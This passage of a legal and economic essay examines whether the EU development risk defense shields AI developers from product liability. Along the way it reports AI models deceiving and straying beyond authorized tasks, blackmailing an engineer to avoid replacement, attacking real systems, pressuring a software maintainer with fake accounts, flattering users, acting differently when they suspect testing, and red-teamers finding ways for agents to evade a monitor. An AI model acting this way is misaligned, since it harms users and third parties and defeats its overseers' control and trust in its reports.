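The leading developers also now hold stronger models than the ones they sell. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, to speed up their own research, where regulators cannot see them. An internal model that never reaches the market cannot give rise to a product liability claim, but its developer can learn from it what to look for in the models it sells.

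In 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of such a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. The public learned this general finding, but only the company has the full results. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a model in this family injured someone through the same tendency, the claimant could compare the shelved model to the fenfluramines and argue that the company had been on notice. The comparison would fail if OpenAI had fixed the problem before the injury, which only its own records are likely to show.

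Employees can carry knowledge out of a company, and in October 2026 OpenAI and three of its safety researchers disagreed over how they had done so. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

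The dispute shows how far an evaluator's knowledge can depend on what a developer lets its staff pass on, though it reveals no hidden defect and an outsider cannot tell from it who is right. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, employees may put fewer doubts in writing, which would leave a later claimant less evidence to find.

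### What developers publish and outsiders find

Developers also publish a lot that could be used against them, partly because some laws now require it. With a major release they usually issue a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what went wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the replacement was said to share its values. After that, no developer could easily claim that nobody had thought of a model blackmailing its users.

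Companies have also reported failures outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results. Publishing such findings makes knowledge that only a rival had count against every developer.

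Sometimes outsiders find a failure before the developer does. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its analysis in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to evade it, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). But the institute ran its test with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research deep access. These cases show that outsiders can discover failures when developers give them access, but not that anyone could discover them at any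 time.

Ordinary users can discover a failure without special access if it is common enough. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained within days that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests had looked good but none of its pre-release tests had measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. If the update had encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine, the injured person could have cited those testers to argue, under the French rule, that the company already knew of the defect. OpenAI could have replied that an uneasy feeling is not knowledge. The claimant would then have done better to argue that existing methods could have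 measured flattery, which doesn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI knew.

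## Whether unpredictable model behavior is an undiscoverable defect

People have known for years that language models sometimes give harmful advice, but before a particular release, perhaps nobody knows that the new model will encourage people with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine. If a user follows that advice and has a seizure, a court could define the defect broadly or narrowly. If it defines the defect as "the model sometimes gives harmful advice", it will find that the danger was known and refuse the development risk defense, but if it defines the defect more narrowly as "this model tells people with epilepsy to stop their medicine", it may find that nobody could have discovered it.

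Lawyers could describe the tenant's muted alarm in at least four ways:

- AI models behave in unexpected ways.
- Models learn to dismiss warnings that keep repeating.
- Models with months of stored memory mute safety alarms.
- This model mutes a carbon monoxide alarm when it holds one rare combination of memories.

The defense in the 2024 directive depends on whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", but the directive doesn't specify how precisely the defect must be described. The injured person's lawyer will prefer a general description, and the company's lawyer will prefer a specific one. Courts have already faced this problem in cases about blood and bottled water.

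### A known danger in an unknown bag

The fullest discussion is in the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), the English hepatitis case in which Mr Justice Burton made his remark about Manchuria. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions given since 1 March 1988, the day the Consumer Protection Act took effect. About one bag of blood in a hundred carried the virus. Specialists had known since the 1970s that transfusions sometimes passed on a form of hepatitis that was neither A nor B, but according to BIICL, no screening test existed until 1989. Britain did not begin screening until September 1991.

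The law firm CMS's *English Hepatitis Litigation* records that the two sides described the defect differently. The blood authorities said that nobody could have discovered the contamination until scientists had identified the virus, a reliable test was readily available, and there was a system for running it. The patients said that infection was a production risk the authorities had always known about.

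Burton found that the wording of the directive did not settle the matter, since each side could object that the other's reading needed extra words. He relied instead on the purpose of the defense, which is to protect producers from the unknown, whereas the authorities' reading would have protected them from a danger they knew about. In his view, a producer that keeps supplying a product with a known danger does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected. It made no difference that the authorities were obliged to supply blood. A rare flaw might qualify for the defense the first time it appeared, but not once accessible information had revealed the problem.

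A product with a known risk may still not be defective if the public fully knows about the danger and accepts it. Burton thought this did not apply to the blood, because doctors had not told patients about the risk, and patients were not expecting "a form of Russian roulette".

In the German mineral water case, a nine-year-old girl was fetching two bottles from her parents' cellar in 1990 when one exploded. Glass entered her left eye, and after an operation she had only 60 percent of her sight. The company refilled 15,000 returnable bottles an hour. Its workers inspected them by eye at several points, a machine shone light through the base and mouth, and a pressure chamber tested them at a third more than the pressure in a filled bottle. The lower courts accepted that even the best inspection system could miss a hairline crack, and dismissed her claim.

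The BGH (1995), Germany's highest civil court, held the company liable for her financial losses and sent her claim for pain and suffering back for a new hearing. It reasoned that people had long known that returnable bottles of fizzy water could explode, so the danger was not a development risk even if nobody could have found this particular crack. The court also said the defense covers only dangers in a product's design, not production flaws. Burton did not accept that limit, but he relied on the German judgment on known dangers.

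A Dutch court reached the opposite result in *Scholten v Sanquin*, which BIICL's *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)* summarizes. Scholten had received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The donor had apparently caught the virus so recently that screening could not yet detect it, and the blood foundation put the chance of such an infection at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but it allowed the defense because detection had been scientifically impossible. In effect, the court considered whether the foundation could have avoided the danger, as well as whether anyone knew of it. BIICL considers this wrong, and Burton was unsure whether the parties had argued the point. The decision also carries little weight against the BGH's because it came from a court of first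 instance.

### Design risks and safety certificates

Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so a later German case about a design is closer to AI than the cases about the bottle and the blood bags, which differed from others of their kind. A man bought a small water heater at a hardware store, installed it himself, and was injured when it exploded two days later. The importer pointed out that this type of heater carried a German safety mark and that a testing company had since found no faults in the device.

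In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013), the BGH refused the importer the development risk defense. It held that the defense requires that the general risk of failure that comes with the chosen design, not the concrete defect in the product that caused the damage, was undiscoverable. Two rounds of testing had missed the danger, but this did not prove that nobody could have recognized it. Likewise, passing every standard evaluation would not prove that the danger in a developer's model was undiscoverable.

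However, the BGH overturned the judgment in the injured man's favor because a theoretical possibility of explosion is not a defect, and the public cannot expect protection against every abstract danger. The lower court had to hear experts on what safety features such a heater needed. A claimant against an AI developer therefore cannot rely throughout the case on a description as general as "models sometimes do unexpected things." That description may help her defeat the defense, but it does not show that the model was defective.

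### Unpredictable answers and new kinds of failure

The nearest equivalent to the infected bag is an individual conversation with a model. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If a developer knows that about one in 100,000 conversations will contain dangerous medical advice but cannot tell which, it is in the same position as the blood authorities, and on Burton's reasoning it cannot use the defense. Much of what people call unpredictability in language models is a known risk of this kind.

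A new kind of failure is harder to classify. In the blood and bottle cases, people already knew how the injury would happen, but the household company might have had no idea that stored memories could turn a model against an alarm. The judges could also have described the danger much more broadly. In the hepatitis case, the authorities' own lawyer said blood was known to carry an inevitable risk of passing on disease from the donor. If that knowledge had been enough to rule out the defense, no newly discovered virus could ever have been a development risk, even for the first patient it infected. Burton's view that a flaw may qualify once as a development risk therefore depends on describing the danger more narrowly.

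A court could sensibly ask what the earlier knowledge would have enabled a developer to do. The warning that models behave unexpectedly gives a tester nothing specific to try, whereas the warning that models learn to dismiss repeated alerts suggests both an obvious test, repeating an alert many times, and a safeguard. This approach fits Advocate General Tesauro's reasoning that producers should bear foreseeable risks because they can do more research or buy insurance. The blood authorities couldn't detect the virus, but they knew roughly how often it occurred and could have insured against the claims. No court has yet applied this approach to AI.

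The wording of a statute can also lead a court to describe the defect more narrowly. When Burton gave judgment, the Australian version of the defense depended on whether science could have revealed "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss. He thought this wording gave producers a better argument than the European text did, though not a conclusive one. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the usefulness of Australia's current law depends partly on how the defense applies to AI.

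### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o shows how the choice of description would affect a real case. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

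Researchers call this behavior sycophancy and had been publishing on it for more than two years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) gave models short descriptions of imaginary users with particular opinions, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat those opinions back. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants, including two from OpenAI, and found that they often apologized for correct answers when a user questioned them, and copied users' mistakes. It also found a likely cause in the training data, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed sycophancy as something to avoid.

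In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt uneasy but did not explicitly report sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had no release test for either. It released the update because the measurements were favorable, despite the testers' unease, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

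The new directive does not apply to an update from 2025. Suppose it did, and a user with epilepsy stopped taking her medicine because the model praised the idea, then had a seizure.

| Description of the defect | What people knew or could find out by the release | Likely result for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots flatter their users | Researchers had published this since 2022 | Fails |
| Training on users' approval can increase flattery | Sharma and colleagues had shown that approval sometimes rewards agreement | Fails |
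| This update praises people for stopping necessary medicine | No published report, but testers could have asked the model | Probably fails |
| This update will praise this user on this day | Nobody could have known | Succeeds, but only if the court rejects the reasoning in the English and German cases |

OpenAI's best argument would be that the published tests mostly checked whether a model changed its answers to suit the user, while the update also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. The company also noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A court might therefore accept that no ready-made test would have caught the problem.

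That would probably not be enough, because a tester could have typed the same messages before the release that users typed after it. The defect was therefore discoverable, and the defense should fail. The user would still have to prove that the update was defective and that its praise led her to stop the medicine. The developer would have a much better case if the fault appeared only after months of stored memory.

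### Whether unpredictability is itself the known risk

Borghetti and Izquierdo Grau argue that unpredictability is a risk everyone knows about when a company sells an AI product. If a court agreed, the developer could not use the development risk defense. According to Izquierdo Grau, few authors have discussed the defense for digital risks, and most of those who have would deny it. He also quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who thought the defense would play a key role for automated vehicles despite its strict conditions, especially where a learning algorithm proved inadequate.

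The directive gives some support to the majority. According to one of its recitals, if a product can by design develop "unexpected behaviour", its manufacturer should still have to pay for the harm that results. The tenant's lawyer would quote it, since the tenant's model changed as it gathered memories. But the recital explains how courts should decide whether a product is defective. It does not mention the development risk defense, and a recital cannot remove a defense that an article grants. The recital also concerns products that learn or gain new features after release, so it applies less clearly to a model that behaves badly from the first day.

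The reply is that this argument would in effect abolish the defense for AI, because no AI developer could ever succeed if knowing that a model may surprise its users counted as knowing of the defect. Yet lawmakers brought AI systems into the directive and kept the defense for products in general. Article 18 also requires a state to justify any new exception to the defense for a category of products. A state would not need to justify an exception for AI if the defense had never been available for it.

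The argument would also apply well beyond AI. Every drug company knows that a new medicine may have side effects nobody has thought of. If that general awareness were enough to defeat the defense, drug companies would lose it too, though lawmakers had medicines in mind when they created it. Supporters can answer that the difference in degree matters, because a pill has a limited number of effects while a general-purpose model is used in new situations every day. That is a good reason for a legislature to treat AI differently, but a weaker reason for a court to read the present clause as if the legislature had already done so.

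The defense should fail when the kind of failure is known and only its timing is unpredictable. When the kind of failure is new, the developer should be allowed to prove that nobody could have found it. Parties may dispute what counts as a new kind, but courts already have to decide that for drugs and chemicals.

Treating unpredictability as common knowledge could also weaken injured people's claims. A developer might argue that, since everyone knows chatbots are unreliable, the public is not entitled to expect anything better. Under Burton's approach, this argument would succeed only if the public knew of the danger and accepted it. Even an express warning might not be enough, because a producer cannot use a warning to exclude its liability.

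Some scholars would avoid the problem by examining how people designed the system and managed its risks, rather than how it behaved. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by making harm look unforeseeable. They would have courts examine features such as the system's safety architecture for evidence of the choices people made. Duffourc, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, observes that AI products have "behavior" where ordinary products have static conditions, and proposes a new category of "risk management defects". If the defect in the tenant's case were the lack of any rule to keep the alarm on, the company could have discovered it by reading its own design documents, without predicting what the model would do. The disadvantage is that a court would then judge how well the company managed its risks, which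 is close to asking whether it was negligent.

### What developers can discover before release

If a court accepts that a failure was of a new kind, the defense depends on what the available methods could have revealed. Developers could find such failures more easily if they could read a model's tendencies directly from its parameters. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its behavior, has a similar aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks because it had proved difficult. The team would instead concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

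The same update reports that researchers can increasingly translate parts of a model's internal activity into text, and that Anthropic uses tools based on this to monitor models in operation. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A developer could fairly tell a court in late 2026 that no accessible method lets anyone inspect a frontier model and list everything it might do.

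It would be harder to argue that nobody could have found the failure by running the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had previously got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly. Their average fell to 86 percent when a question counted as passed only if a model answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants. On average, these models were therefore unreliable on about one question in seven, although a single run would have suggested about one in thirty.

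Simple arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting five tries in a row right is

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86,

or 86 percent. Real errors are not independent, since some questions are much harder for a model than others, but a single good score plainly says little about how a product will behave over months of use. Most of the wrong answers in the exam, 73 percent, came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The exam did not test for dangerous behavior, so it cannot show how often a model would harm someone.

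These results favor claimants when a developer raises the development risk defense. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a question and change its wording, so a failure that this testing reveals "could be discovered", even if the model passed the first time. A developer that ran each safety test only once would struggle to argue that the state of scientific knowledge kept it from finding the failure.

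Some failures may escape repeated testing because the test differs from real life. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when testers asked it separately. A developer that relied on those answers would have misjudged how the model would act. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, which leaves some doubt about how they would act if they believed the situation was real.

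A developer is most likely to succeed with the defense when a failure occurs only in a rare combination of circumstances, does not appear in ordinary tests, and resembles nothing researchers have described. Even then, the developer must prove that a determined search with existing methods would have missed it. In the tenant's case, the experts would have to agree on how many simulated households and months of memory such a search would have covered.

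## Whether the defense discourages safety testing

The household company decides how hard to search for faults before it releases its model, and searching costs money. If the law excuses a company for dangers it never found, searching can also weaken its legal position. Economists and lawyers studied this problem for chemicals and other products long before the first chatbot lawsuits, and they disagree about which rule solves it.

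### What a test is worth to the company

Suppose a test that feeds the model months of simulated memory costs €4 million and always gives the right answer. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a dangerous fault, which would cause €200 million of harm if the company sold the model unchanged. A fix costs €30 million and removes the fault completely.

A company that tests pays for the test every time and for the fix one time in ten:

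€4 million + 0.10 × €30 million = €7 million.

If it sells the model without testing, the expected harm is

0.10 × €200 million = €20 million.

Applying the fix without testing would cost €30 million, more than either of the other options. Testing therefore saves society €13 million on average, but the company's choice depends on how much of the €20 million it has to pay.

| Legal rule | Company's expected cost if it tests | Company's expected cost if it does not | Does testing pay? |
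|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all harm from defects | €7 million | €20 million | Yes |
| It is excused for any danger it did not look for | €7 million | €0 | No |
| It pays if a court finds that it wrongly failed to test | €7 million | €20 million × the chance of that finding | Only if the chance exceeds 35 percent |

Under the second rule, a company that finds the fault has to fix it, because it would otherwise owe €200 million for a danger it knew about. By not testing it saves €7 million and leaves its customers with an expected loss of €20 million. Under the third rule, if *q* is the chance that a court detects the omission and makes the company pay, testing is cheaper when

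*q* × €20 million > €7 million, so *q* > 7/20 = 35 percent.

That chance depends on the injured people suing, their lawyers learning that such a test existed, and a judge accepting that the company should have run it. If the law doubled the damages for a wrongful failure to test, the threshold would fall to 17.5 percent.

Real tests miss some faults, which raises the threshold. Suppose the test catches only 60 percent of dangerous faults, and a court makes the company pay only for harm that the test would have prevented. The expected cost of testing and fixing is then €4 million + 0.10 × 0.60 × €30 million = €5.8 million. The expected preventable harm is 0.10 × 0.60 × €200 million = €12 million, so the chance of detection has to exceed 5.8/12, or about 48 percent.

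European law is closest to the third rule when a suitable test already exists. In Europe the company bears the burden of proof, so omitting a test should disadvantage it more than in California, where the injured person bears the burden on a warning claim. Nobody has measured whether the chance of detection exceeds 35 percent in either place.

The European rule gives companies much less reason to invent tests than to use existing ones, because it can excuse them from liability for a defect that no existing test could have revealed.

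### What the economic models assume

The economic theory of this problem draws heavily on Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the result that strict liability leads companies to acquire the amount of information that is best for society and to take the right amount of care. This is because the company bears the whole loss, as the first row of the table shows, and so weighs the test as society would. For negligence, Shavell found that the outcome depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court examines the company's decision to become informed or only its precautions.

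His model leaves out insurance, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle add. A company that doesn't know whether its product is safe or dangerous can buy a policy priced on the average of the two. If it investigates, it may learn that its product is dangerous and have to pay a higher premium. They show that a company that dislikes uncertainty may prefer to stay ignorant even when the information is free, under strict liability as well as negligence. In the household example, the company would have to dislike uncertainty a great deal to give up €13 million to avoid it. The problem is more serious when testing brings a smaller gain.

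The law professor Wendy Wagner raises a more damaging objection in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She argues that Shavell's result depends on the mistaken assumption that injured people can get the information they need from someone other than the manufacturer. American courts require a person who blames a chemical for her cancer to produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. Often only the manufacturer is in a good position to do that research, so a manufacturer that does none can usually avoid liability. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce.

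Her argument implies that abolishing the development risk defense might not be enough to encourage testing. Suppose the household company had no defense at all, but victims could prove that the model caused their injuries in only one case out of five. Selling the untested model would cost the company an expected €4 million (0.20 × €20 million), still less than the €7 million cost of testing.

How far this applies to AI depends on the harm. Wagner accepts that her claim may not hold for injuries that appear at once, or for rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance. A muted carbon monoxide alarm is closer to those exceptions, since the gas acts quickly and the device may have kept a record. A chatbot that slowly worsens a user's depression fits her claim better. In Ramakrishnan's example, a criminal uses an AI model for a cyberattack. If the developer runs the model on its own servers,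 its logs may show what happened, but if it has published the model's parameters, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Requiring proof of causation therefore rewards developers for publishing parameters, which is the riskier kind of release.

Wagner also distinguishes questions that science cannot practically answer from gaps that exist only because nobody paid for an ordinary study. She would hold manufacturers responsible for those gaps. As an example of the first kind, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals for 18 to 24 months and compare them with three million others.

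The line between the two falls in a different place for AI. If a model fails once in a million conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance that three million of them pass without a failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05.

Three million conversations would therefore give the same 95 percent confidence as the three million animals, and they would be easier to test because a developer can run copies of a model in parallel. This works for short conversations that resemble real use, but simulating three million households, each with months of memory, would take much more work.

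Unlike those who would abolish the defense, Wagner thinks that excusing companies that have tested well could reward research. She objects that American courts offer this excuse unreliably, because plaintiffs can often choose a state that does not recognize it and manufacturers cannot tell in advance how much testing a jury will consider enough. The European defense would not provide this reward, because it does not depend on how hard the defendant looked for risks.

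### Judging a product by later knowledge

Some courts go further and judge a design by what people learned after the company sold it. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, examines how this affects manufacturers, using asbestos as a prominent example. He assumes that a manufacturer must choose a design while it is still uncertain how harmful the product will be. If it expects to pay for harms that come to light later, it has more reason to investigate before the launch. But it cannot act on knowledge that does not exist yet, and research cannot make every product safe. For the remaining risk, judging by hindsight works more like a charge for selling the product.

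Ben-Shahar's survey chapter *Causation and Forseeability* concludes from the economic literature that the law should excuse only the risks that were too expensive to foresee, because wider liability for unlikely harms gives people more reason to learn about them. In the household example, a test is worth running only if it costs less than €17 million, which is the €20 million in expected claims minus the €3 million expected cost of the fix. The European defense does not excuse a risk because it was expensive to discover, but a company facing an €18 million test can still sensibly skip it and accept the expected €20 million in claims rather than spend an expected €21 million on the test and fix.

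The 2024 directive allows limited hindsight, because later discoveries count against a developer for as long as it can update the model. The developer can act on those discoveries while it has that control, but it may also be best placed to make them, and Ben-Shahar (2005) shows that liability weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn more about products already in use. The paper opens with the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and with a newspaper's prediction that the withdrawal would lead to many lawsuits. Similarly, an AI developer that searches its logs for muted alarms may prevent further injuries, but it also produces evidence that people already injured by the model could use against it.

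### What asbestos and PFAS manufacturers knew

Some companies have done safety research and kept the results to themselves. In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville, about a trade magazine that wanted to print an article on asbestosis. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," he wrote, and Brown agreed. The following year, several asbestos companies arranged to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on terms that let them decide whether to publish the results.

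In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported privately that nine of eleven mice in one group had developed lung tumors. Gardner thought the experiment had serious weaknesses and wanted to do a better one, but he died in 1946. A report on the research published in 1951 did not mention the tumors. Lawyers for injured workers obtained Simpson's letters in the 1970s, and the letters became important evidence in later asbestos cases.

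In *The Devil They Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) found a similar pattern for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in products like nonstick pans and waterproof clothing. They compared 39 documents from DuPont and 3M, dated between 1961 and 2006, with the published research. The documents came from lawsuits and are now in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco.

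In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist reported that Teflon materials could enlarge the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 a laboratory funded by DuPont had found that one of the chemicals was highly toxic when inhaled. In 1980 the companies learned that two of eight pregnant workers at a plant handling it had had children with birth defects. They did not publish this, and an internal memo the next year denied any evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at DuPont. The public learned of the toxicity nearly thirty years after 1970 according to one passage in Gaber and colleagues' paper, and about forty years after according to another. Gaber and colleagues concluded that the companies had suppressed unfavorable research and distorted public debate, but found no sign in the archive they studied that the companies had paid for favorable studies.

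These documents are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know, but weaker evidence about the development risk defense. Much of the conduct took place before the defense existed in its European form. Lawyers obtained the papers because they were looking for wrongdoing, so 39 documents from two companies cannot show how common it was. The archives also contain no results from experiments that companies decided never to run.

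The defense would not have helped these companies much if a court had seen the papers. Ordinary animal experiments revealed the dangers, so the defects were discoverable, and under the French rule the companies' own knowledge would have ruled the defense out. Secrecy helped them mainly by keeping injured people from learning that they had a claim. Changing the defense without changing access to evidence would have left that advantage in place.

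### The evidence on innovation and insurance

The main study in favor of the defense is the Fondazione Rosselli's *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (2004), prepared for the European Commission. The Italian research institute concluded that the defense protects innovation because companies can spend money on research that they would otherwise spend on insurance, and that it probably helped keep product liability costs stable in Europe. The institute predicted that without the defense, companies in high-technology and high-risk industries would have great difficulty finding reasonably priced insurance for undiscoverable defects, and consumers would suffer in the long run.

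The study also argued that the defense pushes companies to keep up with the state of the art, which would encourage testing. But a company has to pay for defects that accessible knowledge would have revealed whether or not the defense exists, so abolishing the defense would not weaken its reason to keep up with the research. The defense only changes what a company owes for defects that keeping up would not have revealed.

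The study is weak evidence. Its most important conclusions are predictions about what would happen without the defense, and the manufacturers and insurers who know most about the costs have an interest in the answer. It deals with innovation and insurance, so even if it is right, it does not show whether the defense makes companies test more or less. It is also more than twenty years old and does not specifically address AI models.

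Experience without the defense is also inconclusive. Germany has held drug companies liable for undiscoverable side effects since 1978, and its drug industry and insurers have survived. But German law caps that liability and requires the companies to have financial cover, so the example shows only that capped liability is insurable. Finland and Luxembourg have excluded the defense for all products, but together they have less than 2 percent of the EU's population. A manufacturer that sells across Europe is unlikely to redesign its research program for them, so comparing companies there with companies elsewhere would probably not reveal the defense's effect, even if it were large.

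The case against the defense has a similar gap in its evidence. Wagner found in 1997 that apparently nobody had studied how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms, either empirically or by systematically analyzing court decisions. The shortage of research on chemicals is consistent with the theory, but weak regulation and the lack of commercial reward for such research could also explain it.

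### When research becomes evidence against its author

The opposite danger is that companies will study and record less because courts use their research against them. If the engineer's chat message about the muted alarms defeats the household company's defense, the company's lawyers may tell engineers to stop discussing odd results in writing, and managers may run fewer simulations. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances. A careful record can help a company prove it acted reasonably, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence of causation and of what the company knew, which in America can lead to punitive damages.

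A duty to publish could discourage testing further. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares companies that must disclose what they learn about their products with companies that may keep quiet. Disclosure helps consumers once a company has the information. But companies investigate more when they can stay silent about bad results, so society could be better off without the duty. The finding holds both when companies are not liable for harm and when they are liable only for negligence.

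Polinsky and Shavell find that companies under strict liability are indifferent about revealing risks, so a duty to disclose no longer discourages research. This gives some support to abolishing the defense, which would bring European law closer to full strict liability. In practice, companies still worry about their reputations, and Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad conduct can raise a jury's award even where the plaintiff does not have to prove fault. He considers strict liability a partial solution at most. It could make the problem worse in one respect, because evidence that a product causes harm is more damaging to a company that cannot defend itself by showing it took reasonable care.

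Abolishing the defense would also remove one opportunity to examine a company's research, because a developer that pleads the defense invites requests for its test results. Similarly, some scholars prefer negligence because lawyers who have to prove carelessness investigate a company's internal decisions and sometimes expose dangerous conduct. Ramakrishnan sees merit in this argument but doubts that it justifies making an injured person's case harder for everyone else's benefit. He also notes that plaintiffs in the early chatbot cases have looked for evidence of wrongdoing anyway, because it can increase their damages.

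Those cases suggest that a company cannot protect itself simply by testing less, because plaintiffs can use a lack of testing against it. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a single week. In its defense, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

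The asbestos and PFAS papers also suggest that the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing research more than from doing it. Companies need to know something about their own products to make them work, and a frontier developer can hardly improve a model without studying how it fails. But a company can study its products and still avoid the experiments most likely to produce bad news. Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, companies spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful, so outside scientists cannot always provide the missing evidence.

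Having courts ignore the engineer's message would be a poor remedy, because it would protect companies that found a danger and did nothing. It would be better to make skipping a test as costly as a bad result, and lawmakers could also give some protection to companies that disclose problems promptly. Wagner (2022) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules should require companies to disclose what they know and to investigate what they have chosen not to know. If the household company expected to lose the defense for skipping the simulation, it would no longer save money by telling its engineers not to run it.

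## External yardsticks for what was knowable

Before a court can hold a skipped test against the household company, it has to decide which tests the company should have run. The people best placed to answer are the defendant's own engineers. One proposed fix is to judge what was knowable by an external yardstick, a dated source that the defendant does not control, such as a code of practice, a technical standard, a government test report or a public list of past failures. A judge can already admit such a document as evidence. Lawmakers could go further and give it a fixed legal effect.

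### How a court would use one

In the earlier example, a model goes on sale on 1 March 2027 and a tenant is injured on 20 September. The court would first fix the date for judging what was knowable, probably September under the EU's 2024 directive and March in most American states. It would then need the edition of the yardstick that was public on that date, since a later one could make the danger look more obvious than it was then.

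Next, the court would compare the failure with those recorded in the yardstick. If none matched, it would ask which tests the yardstick called for. If the company had saved a copy of the model, experts could run those tests on it.

| What the yardstick contained at the relevant date | Effect on the company's European defense |
|---|---|
| A report that a similar model had muted a safety alarm after months of use | Fails, unless the company shows that its own model differed in a way that mattered |
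| Advice to test models with as much stored memory as customers build up | Fails if that test would have exposed the fault |
| A warning that models with long memories behave less predictably | Little effect, because the warning gives a tester nothing specific to try |
| Nothing relevant | Still open, and the company must prove that no other accessible knowledge could have revealed the fault |

In California, the tenant bears the burden of proof on a warning claim, so an external yardstick that contains nothing relevant would not help her.

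### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter, which defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

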